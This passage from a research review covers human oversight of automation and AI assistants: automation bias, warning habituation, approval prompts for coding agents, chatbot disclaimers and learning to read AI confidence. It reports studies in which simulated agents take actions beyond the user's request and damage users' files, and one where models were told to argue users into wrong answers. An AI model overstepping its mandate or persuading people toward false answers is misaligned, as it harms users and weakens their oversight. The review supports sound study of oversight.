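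The table does not support the idea that a longer run of success makes the next failure harder to catch. Among students with no earlier failure, fewer made errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Among students with an earlier failure, the only two errors came after the longer run. This might mean that the effect of the earlier failure fades, but two people are far too few to tell.

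The share of necessary readings that the students looked at did not fall significantly from block to block, although their ratings of trust rose over the first three blocks when the aid made no mistakes. The share averaged 92.0% among students who had experienced no earlier failure and 97.4% among those who had. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected something like what Luedtke and Moebus call learned carelessness. When a person skips part of a check and nothing bad happens, the time saved acts as a reward, and the person skips a little more next time. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can continue. Perhaps two hours was too short for carelessness to grow, or the instruction to check everything held it back.

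Training can include this kind of experience. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people work with a similar diagnostic aid, and exposed some of them to rare failures of the aid during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. About five of the 24 followed a wrong diagnosis, most of them after an incomplete check. That was too few to show how far the training prevented such errors.

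The benefit may not extend to every kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) taught people about automation bias directly, which reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. The second experiment of Manzey and colleagues doesn't show whether experiencing a failure would reduce omission errors, because an alarm alerted the students to every fault. A student who has learned to question a diagnosis may still overlook a fault that sets off no alarm. Similarly, an office worker who has learned to doubt a chatbot's figures may not notice that it has left out a relevant deduction.

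Parasuraman and Manzey's review states that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This fits all of these experiments if it means that training cannot eliminate commission errors. It is too pessimistic if it means that training has no effect, since one early failure cut those errors from nine to two.

Other evidence on the effect of failures is less encouraging. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people did two simple tasks and could hand one of them, telling letters from numbers, to an automated system. Between 35% and 50% of the student participants used it, depending on the workload, and that share did not drop after the system failed. In another experiment, a third of pilots kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. In the flight simulations with constant reliability, the automation failed repeatedly, yet participants got worse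 at detecting the failures over the session.

A likely reason for the difference is that some people found out about the failures and others didn't. In the spacecraft simulation, if a student sent the wrong repair order, the alarm stayed red and the student had to run the damaged system by hand until the right repair was complete, so the mistake would have been hard to miss. When someone overlooks a needle on an engine gauge or an error by a chatbot, the automation seems to have worked, so people may learn less from ten such failures than from one they notice. This doesn't explain the behavior of Riley's pilots, who may have known of the failure but expected the system to recover, or thought the other task was more important.

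### Is it rational to look away?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) objected that researchers were calling people complacent without showing that they had done anything wrong. Someone with several tasks cannot watch everything, so a sensible person rarely checks a machine that rarely fails, and will miss some of its failures. Moray and Inagaki argued that a person is complacent only if they check the machine less often than they should, and that researchers can't establish this from a low detection rate.

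A small calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that a failure stays visible for ten seconds, the time Singh, Singh and Saha allowed for a response, and that a person glances at the gauge at regular intervals and never misreads it. A glance every 12 seconds then catches 83% of failures, and one every 30 seconds catches 33%. These are almost exactly the detection rates from 1993. The apparently complacent participants could therefore have differed from the apparently alert ones only by waiting 18 seconds longer between glances. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a lapse in tracking or fuel management.

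Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They assigned a penalty to every way of dividing attention in the flight simulation and worked out which had the lowest. According to their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to data from earlier participants. Those with constant, highly reliable automation had used a strategy with a higher penalty than the others, which supports the charge of poor monitoring. But these participants became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that complacency should have made them less efficient, so it does not explain the poor monitoring.

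The best strategy for monitoring automation depends on how serious a missed failure is, and most of these experiments didn't tell participants. Manzey and colleagues, for example, paid each student €70 for completing the study. A student who cared only about the money lost nothing by following a wrong diagnosis, but one who imagined a real crew on board should have checked every reading twice. Because the experiments didn't settle how serious an error was, researchers cannot say which strategy was best.

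Those who consider complacency a real failing reply that people miss things even when looking straight at them. Researchers laid the gauges over the tracking display in the middle of the screen, where participants had to look anyway. Participants still missed failures, which suggests that rarely glancing at the gauges was not the only reason they missed them.

In the first spacecraft experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. While the aid was right, they had spent as long on each reading as the students who later caught the error. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, while those who missed it went on at their usual pace. They kept checking but had stopped taking in what they saw, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

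In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report them, and three of these four said that the flow of nitrogen was normal when it was much too low. Only one student had seen and remembered the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 who caught the error, four could not recall everything they had checked.

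These numbers are small, and the researchers asked their questions after the students had decided. The three students had just accepted a wrong diagnosis that implied a normal nitrogen flow, so they may have seen the low reading and later remembered a normal one. They would still have failed to use the evidence, but because of memory or interpretation rather than attention. The researchers think misunderstanding is unlikely because they had trained the students thoroughly and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

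Moray and Inagaki's argument does not easily cover these cases. They can defend a person who saves effort by looking less often, but a student who opens four readings and absorbs none of them has made the effort to check and learned nothing from it. One could reply that concentrating also takes effort, and that a quick look is a reasonable way to save it after many correct diagnoses. On that view, however, the student would have done better to skip the check altogether. Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore holds against much of the gauge-watching research, where experimenters counted only missed failures, but it is much weaker when applied to the errors of people who looked.

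### What people say about their trust

Many researchers ask people how much they trust a system, partly because a questionnaire is much easier than recording every glance. In these experiments, the answers were only loosely related to how people monitored the system. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, trust dropped sharply among students who experienced the early failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level. The students kept checking almost everything even as their trust recovered, so a researcher who had only the questionnaires would have wrongly concluded that the failure no longer affected them.

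Bailey and Scerbo found that trust rose and monitoring declined as reliability increased. This comparison between more and less reliable systems does not show that the people who trusted a given system most watched it least, because reliability could have affected trust and monitoring separately.

General attitudes to machines may predict monitoring somewhat better. Gawron describes a study in which Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire on how readily they rely on automation, such as cash machines, and then two 40-minute monitoring sessions. Students who scored above the middle of the group monitored worse than those below it. They also did worse at tracking, which they did by hand, and complacency about automation would not explain that. Questionnaire scores correlated with proneness to boredom (0.60) and everyday lapses of attention (0.71), so the questionnaire may have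 identified people who find it hard to concentrate on anything for long.

### From gauges to AI answers

An AI user who checks answers while doing other work is in much the same position as the participants who had several tasks. The flight simulations suggest that testing how well people spot a chatbot's mistakes when they have nothing else to do will overestimate how many they catch on a busy day. People probably also look without seeing when they check a chatbot's answers. A worker who opens each source a chatbot cites, glances at it and closes it has checked every answer by most measures, but may not have noticed that the source doesn't match the answer.

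But the spacecraft students had advantages that few users of AI assistants have. Every fault had a known set of symptoms, two to four readings were usually enough to check a diagnosis, and when the aid was wrong those readings always contradicted it. The students knew to start checking when an alarm went off, and if their decision was wrong, they could see within about a minute that a light had stayed red. When a chatbot advises a worker on how to reply to an angry customer, no instrument shows the correct reply and two experts might disagree about it, so the worker could concentrate fully and still not know whether the advice was good.

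Some uses of AI are closer to checking the gauges in the laboratory studies, as when a programmer runs code that an AI wrote or a clerk checks a total that an assistant took from an invoice against the invoice itself. The main risks in such work are that people look too rarely or fail to take in what they see, both of which the studies measured. With open-ended answers, the user first has to work out what would count as evidence of a mistake.

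Participants could not tell from the gauges which faults the engine routine was about to miss, so they could learn only how often it failed. AI assistants do offer cues to their mistakes, such as stated confidence. Because the routine gave no such cues, none of the monitoring experiments could show whether people learn to use them.

The experiments were also very short. Manzey and colleagues point out that effects that take months or years to develop at work had to appear in their laboratory within a couple of hours. Their students encountered a second failure at most two hours after the first, while the memory was fresh and an experimenter was nearby. No one has shown that the caution would last through the months that may separate serious errors in ordinary use.

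Employers could shorten those gaps by planting failures in the kind of practice with feedback that Hogarth and Soyer recommend. The planted failures would have to resemble the chatbot's real mistakes, because practising on clumsy errors teaches people little about fluent ones.

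## Repeated exposure to warnings and approval prompts

Unlike the automation in the monitoring experiments, many AI tools show warnings and ask for approval. These cues are meant to help people know when to be careful, but they usually appear far more often than real problems do. A programmer may approve a hundred harmless commands from an AI tool before seeing a harmful one. Most of the good experiments on how this repetition affects people come from computer security, where the warnings are about unsafe websites, downloads and apps.

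### Warnings in a brain scanner

For a long time, researchers mostly assumed that people ignored security warnings because of habituation. Vance and colleagues list eleven earlier experiments, none of which followed people beyond a single session. In seven of them, the experimenters inferred habituation from other behaviour. In one, by Krol and others, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those later blamed the warnings they saw every day. People often don't know why they overlooked something, so this is weak evidence. Bravo-Lillo and others came closer to measuring habituation. They showed people the same message many times in quick succession, then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

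Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to look for habituation. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further showings. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance between showings.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, extended this work to five consecutive days. They scanned 15 people once a day while tracking their eye movements. Each day, the participants saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form, and 20 others in four versions each, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The participants rated the severity of every warning.

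Participants' eyes came to rest on a warning (a fixation) an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. A night away from the warnings restored about 0.37 fixations. In their 2018 account of the same experiment, Vance and colleagues estimate that each repeat within a day reduced fixations by about 0.25, so a night reversed roughly half of the drop from a day's three repeats. The brain scans showed no significant recovery on the last day.

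Participants might have grown tired of lying in a scanner and looking at 260 images a day. Tiredness should weaken responses to new and repeated images alike, so the researchers included 20 new pictures of ordinary software each day and compared responses to these with responses to the repeated images.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in fixations but didn't stop it. Within a day, each repeat reduced fixations by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and 0.20 for a changing one. Over all 20 showings in the week, the estimated reductions were about 2.2 for the unchanging warning and 1.7 for the changing one. The advantage is modest by this measure, but participants saw the same four variants every day, which may have made the variants less novel.

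Fewer fixations don't necessarily lead to worse decisions, because a person can recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still obey it. The participants in the scanner did not have to decide whether to obey the warnings.

### Three weeks of app permissions

To see whether behaviour changes too, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones. They asked students to download and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. They analysed data from the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. Before each download, the store listed the permissions that the app wanted. Four permissions were forbidden, including deleting the user's photos and charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on these before they started. The researchers pretended to have no connection with the store. They also warned that anyone who reviewed too many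 dangerous apps might lose course credit. The students saw an average of 4.7 permission lists a day, and about 37% of the lists contained a forbidden permission.

The list always looked the same for 55 of the students, while its appearance kept changing for the other 47. At the start, both groups turned down 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, students whose list looked the same turned down 55%, and those whose list changed in appearance turned down 76%.

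In the researchers' statistical model, each further list lowered the odds of a correct refusal by about 2.7% if its appearance stayed the same and by 1.2% if it changed. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds, enough to undo the effect of about 29 lists with the same appearance. The estimate for the break is shaky because it is significant on a one-sided test but falls just short of significance on a two-sided one.

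The students may also have reasonably concluded that the warnings were empty, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect. But installing these apps was just as harmless for students whose lists changed in appearance, and students were randomly assigned to one kind of list or the other. The crying-wolf effect therefore can't easily explain the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups. It could explain some or all of the 11-point drop in refusals among students whose lists kept changing, but so could boredom with the task or habituation that the changes in appearance didn't prevent.

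Because the analysis covers only apps with forbidden permissions, it can't show whether the students became more willing to accept apps in general or worse at telling risky apps from safe ones.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask the user's permission before some of the steps in a task, such as editing files or running commands. Like the permission lists in the app store, these prompts keep the same format while their content changes, and only the content can show whether a step is safe to approve.

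The largest set of figures on approval prompts comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users are clicking without reading. The rate alone is poor evidence for this, because if one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The fact that users reject plans more often is better evidence, because it suggests they still say no when they have something worth reading. But a user may reject a safe plan because they would prefer another approach, and plans are also easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give users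 the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

Anthropic also tested whether reviewers catch a plainly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

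The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not harm their own code, so programmers guarding their own files might do better. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts in its product with an automated check, and a low catch rate helped its case. The overall figure is a simple count of over a thousand people, and Anthropic's interest is no reason to dismiss it, but an independent repeat would be valuable.

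The fall from 17% to 5% should be interpreted more cautiously because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic says that the swap came "partway through each session" but does not say whether the point was chosen at random. Testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have clicked faster from the start. If so, they would have caught fewer dangerous commands even without any decline in attention.

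Even if the fall is real, the testers may not have become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Suppose that early in a session they rejected 3% of harmless prompts, about the rate at which users reject prompts in general. With a catch rate of 17%, that gives a d′ of about 0.93. If they later caught only 5% of dangerous commands and rejected about 0.5% of harmless ones, their d′ would be the same, and only their acceptance threshold would have moved.

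People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through an imaginary day, approving or denying each of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked an average of 59.6% of the seven and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The prompts described every action in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. There were also few prompts, and more than a third were for actions that exceeded the user's request, so participants had good reason to keep reading.

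Showing fewer prompts does not necessarily solve the problem. Another 35 of Yan's participants first chose whether the assistant could take each of four types of action freely, only after asking, or never. They mostly chose "ask" and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Yet when asked to approve an action that went beyond the task, they did so 67% of the time, compared with 40% among participants who had to decide on every action. Setting these rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan put all the later recruits into the rule-setting group.

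Programmers' own accounts suggest that they save their attention for riskier requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. But 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher, because the answers were self-reported.

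Reading an approval prompt carefully helps little when the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of mishaps with users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine but executes whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only mishaps, so they can't show how often users approve such commands safely.

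### What is known about chatbot disclaimers

A chatbot's disclaimer can be a permanent notice beside the conversation or a sentence within an answer. Disclaimers within medical answers have nearly disappeared. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 a set of 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated the model's own limits, such as not being qualified to give medical advice.

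| Year of the models' release | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The count excludes answers that only told the user to see a doctor. The researchers also queried the models through APIs, where an app's standing notice would not appear. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

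People are unlikely to get used to ignoring a disclaimer that appears in only one answer out of a hundred. A more likely problem is that someone who remembers the disclaimers of 2023 may assume an answer without one is safer. Models that diagnosed medical images more accurately did tend to give fewer disclaimers, so their absence is some evidence of accuracy when comparing models, but it does not help a patient work out which of one model's answers are wrong. Disclaimer rates also varied widely between developers. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 69% of its chest X-ray answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included them in none.

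Researchers have studied standing notices and other warnings in chatbots much less than security warnings. The closest thing to a field experiment is *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser extension for two weeks. A different AI model checked every answer for problems such as overconfidence and invented facts. It flagged about 44% of answers, but users saw the flags only in the second week. After a flagged answer, they challenged the chatbot, checked a claim or asked for sources 8.7% of the time when the flag was hidden and 10.8% when it was visible. The difference was not statistically significant, although 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms.

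The visible flags had little measurable effect even while they were new, so habituation is probably not the reason. One week is also too short to show whether people would later stop noticing the flags. They might have good reason to, since users rated about a third of the visible flags they assessed as unhelpful. Some people also took the extension's message that it had found no issues as confirmation that an answer was right, which the check could not establish.

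Other work on disclaimers mostly infers habituation without following anyone over time. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short texts and say, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer, and placement had no significant effect. Todkar suggests that people have learned to overlook such notices. But the question probably measured very little, since people reported being influenced by a disclaimer even when the text had none.

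*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites research in which disclaimers often had no effect on experienced AI users, and other studies in which disclaimers made people more cautious. Comparing experienced and inexperienced users can't show that experience caused the difference, because early adopters may have cared less about warnings to begin with. The common claim that users stop reading chatbot disclaimers is therefore plausible but rests mainly on the security experiments. Researchers have not yet measured how attention to a constantly displayed notice changes over months of use.

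### Habituation, fatigue or a correct lesson

Habituation is only one possible reason people respond less to repeated warnings. They may also be tired, which weakens their response to everything, or they may have learned, correctly, that most warnings are false alarms. Writers on AI agents tend to use "approval fatigue" for all of these, but redesigning the warnings or giving users a break would do little if users ignore the warnings because they are nearly always wrong.

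| What the researcher does | Habituation | Fatigue | Learned low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the look of the warning but not its meaning | The response returns | Little change | Little change, unless users take it for a new kind of warning |
| Shows something unfamiliar late in a session | Normal response | Weak response | Normal response |
| Lets users rest overnight | The response partly returns, then fades faster | The response returns | No change |
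| Makes warnings right more often and lets users find out | Little change | Little change | The response returns |

The new pictures in the scanner experiment and the changing lists in the app store are tests of this kind, and both suggest that habituation causes a large part of the decline. All three explanations could still account for Anthropic's result, because 50 harmless prompts in one sitting could bore people, tire them and teach them that the prompts rarely matter. Planting a second dangerous command the next morning would help separate these explanations. If the testers had only been tired, the share who catch it should return to about 17%, while a rate still near 5% would suggest that they had learned to expect the prompts to be harmless.

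In ordinary work, it is harder to tell why people's reviewing changes with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by humans did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

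Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the code may have improved because the agents were updated during the study. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Workload may also have contributed, since the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

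Learning that most prompts are false alarms can justify less reading, in line with Moray and Inagaki's objection to the complacency research. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. If reading a prompt takes that long and always catches a harmful command, and such a command would destroy a day's work, then reading saves time overall only when more than about one prompt in 3,600 is harmful. For a command that would lose a company 1,000 hours, the threshold is one in 450,000. A programmer who sees a hundred prompts a day would take 36 working days to see 3,600 of them and about 20 years to see 450,000. Programmers therefore can't learn from personal experience whether the rarest and worst commands are common enough to justify reading every prompt.

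Users can avoid part of this problem by deciding from the content of a request how closely to read it. Most of the programmers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues say they slow down for deletions and requests for higher privileges. A user who has learned to do this may approve nearly everything and still catch many of the dangerous commands, provided that those commands, unlike the setup script, look different from harmless ones.

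## Experiments on learning from an AI's confidence and advice

Programmers who slow down when an agent wants to delete something have learned to treat some requests as riskier than others. To test whether people can also learn how much to trust an AI's stated confidence or its advice, researchers need to know which outputs were right and control whether participants find out. Several groups have run such experiments, and their results depend heavily on the feedback participants get on whether the AI was right.

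### Learning to read stated confidence

In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, 200 people watched one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, they saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, learned the answer immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgment. Every colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do better than guessing only by working out what the confidence figure meant.

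The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of four AIs. All four were right half the time, but they differed in how their confidence related to their accuracy.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct verdicts, trials 1–10 | Correct verdicts, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
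| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI misled people at first. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. With the standard AI, they went from accepting 72% of right answers to 90%, and from accepting 48% of wrong answers to 18%. If we treat the group as a single person, d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, while the acceptance threshold c changed little, from −0.27 to −0.18. Like user A in the earlier example, these participants improved by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which took about nine minutes.

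However, they were learning an unusually good cue. Someone who used the confidence figure perfectly would have given correct verdicts 97% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 4. In the earlier example, the chatbot's high-confidence answers are right 90% of the time and its low-confidence answers 65%, so the marks alone give a d′ of only about 1. People would probably need to see many more answers to learn how much to rely on such a weak cue.

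### How one mistake changes the next judgment

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model that works in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 10% becomes −2.2. In the model,

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence.

Here b is the user's baseline trust and w is the weight they give to stated confidence. A user with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. A user with w = 0 ignores it, and one with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

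After each answer, the user compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the accuracy they had expected, and adjusts both numbers:

error = outcome − perceived accuracy

new b = b + learning rate for b × error

new w = w + learning rate for w × error × log-odds of stated confidence

This is the delta rule applied to two quantities. The last term makes the change in w depend on the AI's confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence lowers w, but one given with 10% confidence raises it, because the low confidence was warranted. At 50% confidence the log-odds is 0, so only b changes.

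Suppose a new user of the overconfident AI starts with b = 0.60 and w = 0.60, close to the averages that Li and Steyvers estimated. The AI gives an answer with 90% confidence. The log-odds of perceived accuracy is 0.60 + 0.60 × 2.20 = 1.92, so the user thinks the answer is 87% likely to be right. The answer is wrong, so the error is −0.87. For wrong answers from this AI, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. The new b is 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.87 = 0.20, and the new w is 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.20 = 0.50.

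Suppose the next answer also comes with 90% confidence and is right. The learning rates for right answers were 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w.

| | b | w | Perceived accuracy at 90% confidence | Perceived accuracy at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 87% | 65% |
| After the wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 79% | 55% |
| After the right answer | 0.26 | 0.76 | 87% | 56% |

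After one failure and one success, the user trusts high-confidence answers as much as before but trusts low-confidence ones less. Over 50 trials, such changes lowered the average b to −1.9 and raised w to about 2.8. At the start, participants would have thought an answer more likely right than wrong if the AI's confidence was above roughly 25%. By the end, this threshold had risen to about 66%. The best threshold was 75%, so they still trusted the AI slightly too readily.

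The model correctly predicted 75% of people's verdicts, but its estimates may not measure only what people believed. It assumes that someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right will accept such answers 70% of the time. If people instead accept any answer that seems more likely right than wrong, some of the rise in w could have come from people becoming more decisive rather than better informed.

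The reversed AI was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who used it got 60% or fewer of their verdicts right, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Almost all of them had probably started by expecting confidence to go with accuracy, as participants generally did. By the end, the average w was 0.01 among those who never learned and −2.15 among those who did. Those who never learned had therefore stopped following the confidence figure but had not started to interpret it in reverse.

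Li and Steyvers attribute the difference to learning rates. After a wrong answer, the learning rate for w was 0.50 among learners and 0.015 among the others. But they estimated these rates from the same verdicts they used to divide people into the two groups, so the rates describe the difference more than they explain it. The result still suggests that people adjust the strength of a familiar cue more easily than they reverse its meaning.

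### A burst of confident mistakes

The AIs in that experiment behaved the same way throughout. An older study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), tested what happens when a dependable AI goes wrong for a while and then recovers. Participants saw an AI's answers to 60 made-up questions, along with its confidence in each answer. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10¢ on their verdict, and then learned the outcome. The simulated AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For some participants, though, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and given with at least 70% confidence.

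People who encountered these five mistakes bet 5¢ on average, compared with 7¢ among those who did not. The researchers also varied the number of mistakes and looked at the last 20 questions, long after the AI had returned to normal.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after question 40 | Correct verdicts after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% |
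| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% |

After people had seen the AI make five mistakes, their later verdicts on whether it was right were again almost as accurate as those of people who had seen none, but they still bet 1.5¢ less. This reluctance cost them money. A winning bet gained as much as a losing bet lost, so to earn the most, they should have bet the full 10¢ whenever they thought their verdict was more likely right than wrong.

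A simple running average of past outcomes doesn't fit this slow recovery. With a learning rate of 0.1, only about 7% of the drop in trust would remain 25 questions after the mistakes. In the worked example above, trust in highly confident answers also recovers too quickly, after a single success. Participants may have reasonably inferred that an AI that had failed without warning could do so again, and neither model includes this inference.

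Five right answers given with low confidence affected bets less than the confident mistakes did, but they reduced earnings almost as much, from 5.2¢ to 4.2¢ a question, compared with 4.0¢ after the confident mistakes. Distrust also carried over from one type of question to another. When the AI made its confident mistakes on only one type of question, either maths or trivia, bets fell by about 0.9¢ on that type and by 0.5¢ on the other.

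### Noticing miscalibration without help

All of those participants learned every outcome. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how people manage without this feedback. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. An AI then gave its own answer and a confidence level, and participants could change their answers. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

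After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. On 30 further photographs, the overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong advice. It raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the well-calibrated AI.

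In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers gave feedback on each practice photograph and told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. This time, 76% recognised underconfidence and 74% recognised overconfidence. Being told probably mattered much more than the feedback. If an AI is right 70% of the time, the share of right answers in a sample of ten varies by about 14 points from chance alone, so nobody could reliably detect a gap of 10 points without seeing more than 80 answers.

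Warning people that the AI was overconfident did not improve their accuracy any more than advice without the warning had. They accepted wrong advice less often (32% of the time instead of 41%), but they also rejected more of the right advice. They had come to trust the AI's answers less, as well as its confidence, although the answers were just as accurate. In signal detection terms, the warning mostly raised their threshold for accepting advice. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, by contrast, participants learned to treat confident and hesitant answers differently, but they had 50 outcomes to learn from and a much larger miscalibration to detect.

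*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* also found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated without feedback, in this case on a medical task. In the study, 418 British adults rated an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions without ever learning the diagnoses. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced it. The result is only weak evidence that calibration did not improve, because the researchers could not get a statistical model of changes in calibration over the 15 cases to work. Fifteen cases also give people little chance to improve.

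### An adviser that argues its case

Chatbots often give reasons for their answers, and users can question them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, one at a time, and answered each again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The fourth used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Some participants in the fourth experiment talked to another person instead.

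The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. Across the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Feedback | AI always right before | AI right half the time before | AI never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
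| 1 | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When people received feedback, they relied more on an AI that had been right. Without feedback, they followed an AI that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had been right four times. The difference between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that people preferred the bad adviser.

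The percentages in Experiment 3 are lower because the AI had a much harder case to make on the final question. In Experiments 1 and 2, the researchers chose a question that the participant had been unsure of. In Experiment 3, they chose the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and had the AI argue for the wrong answer. Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose who received it, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 compared students recruited at different times.

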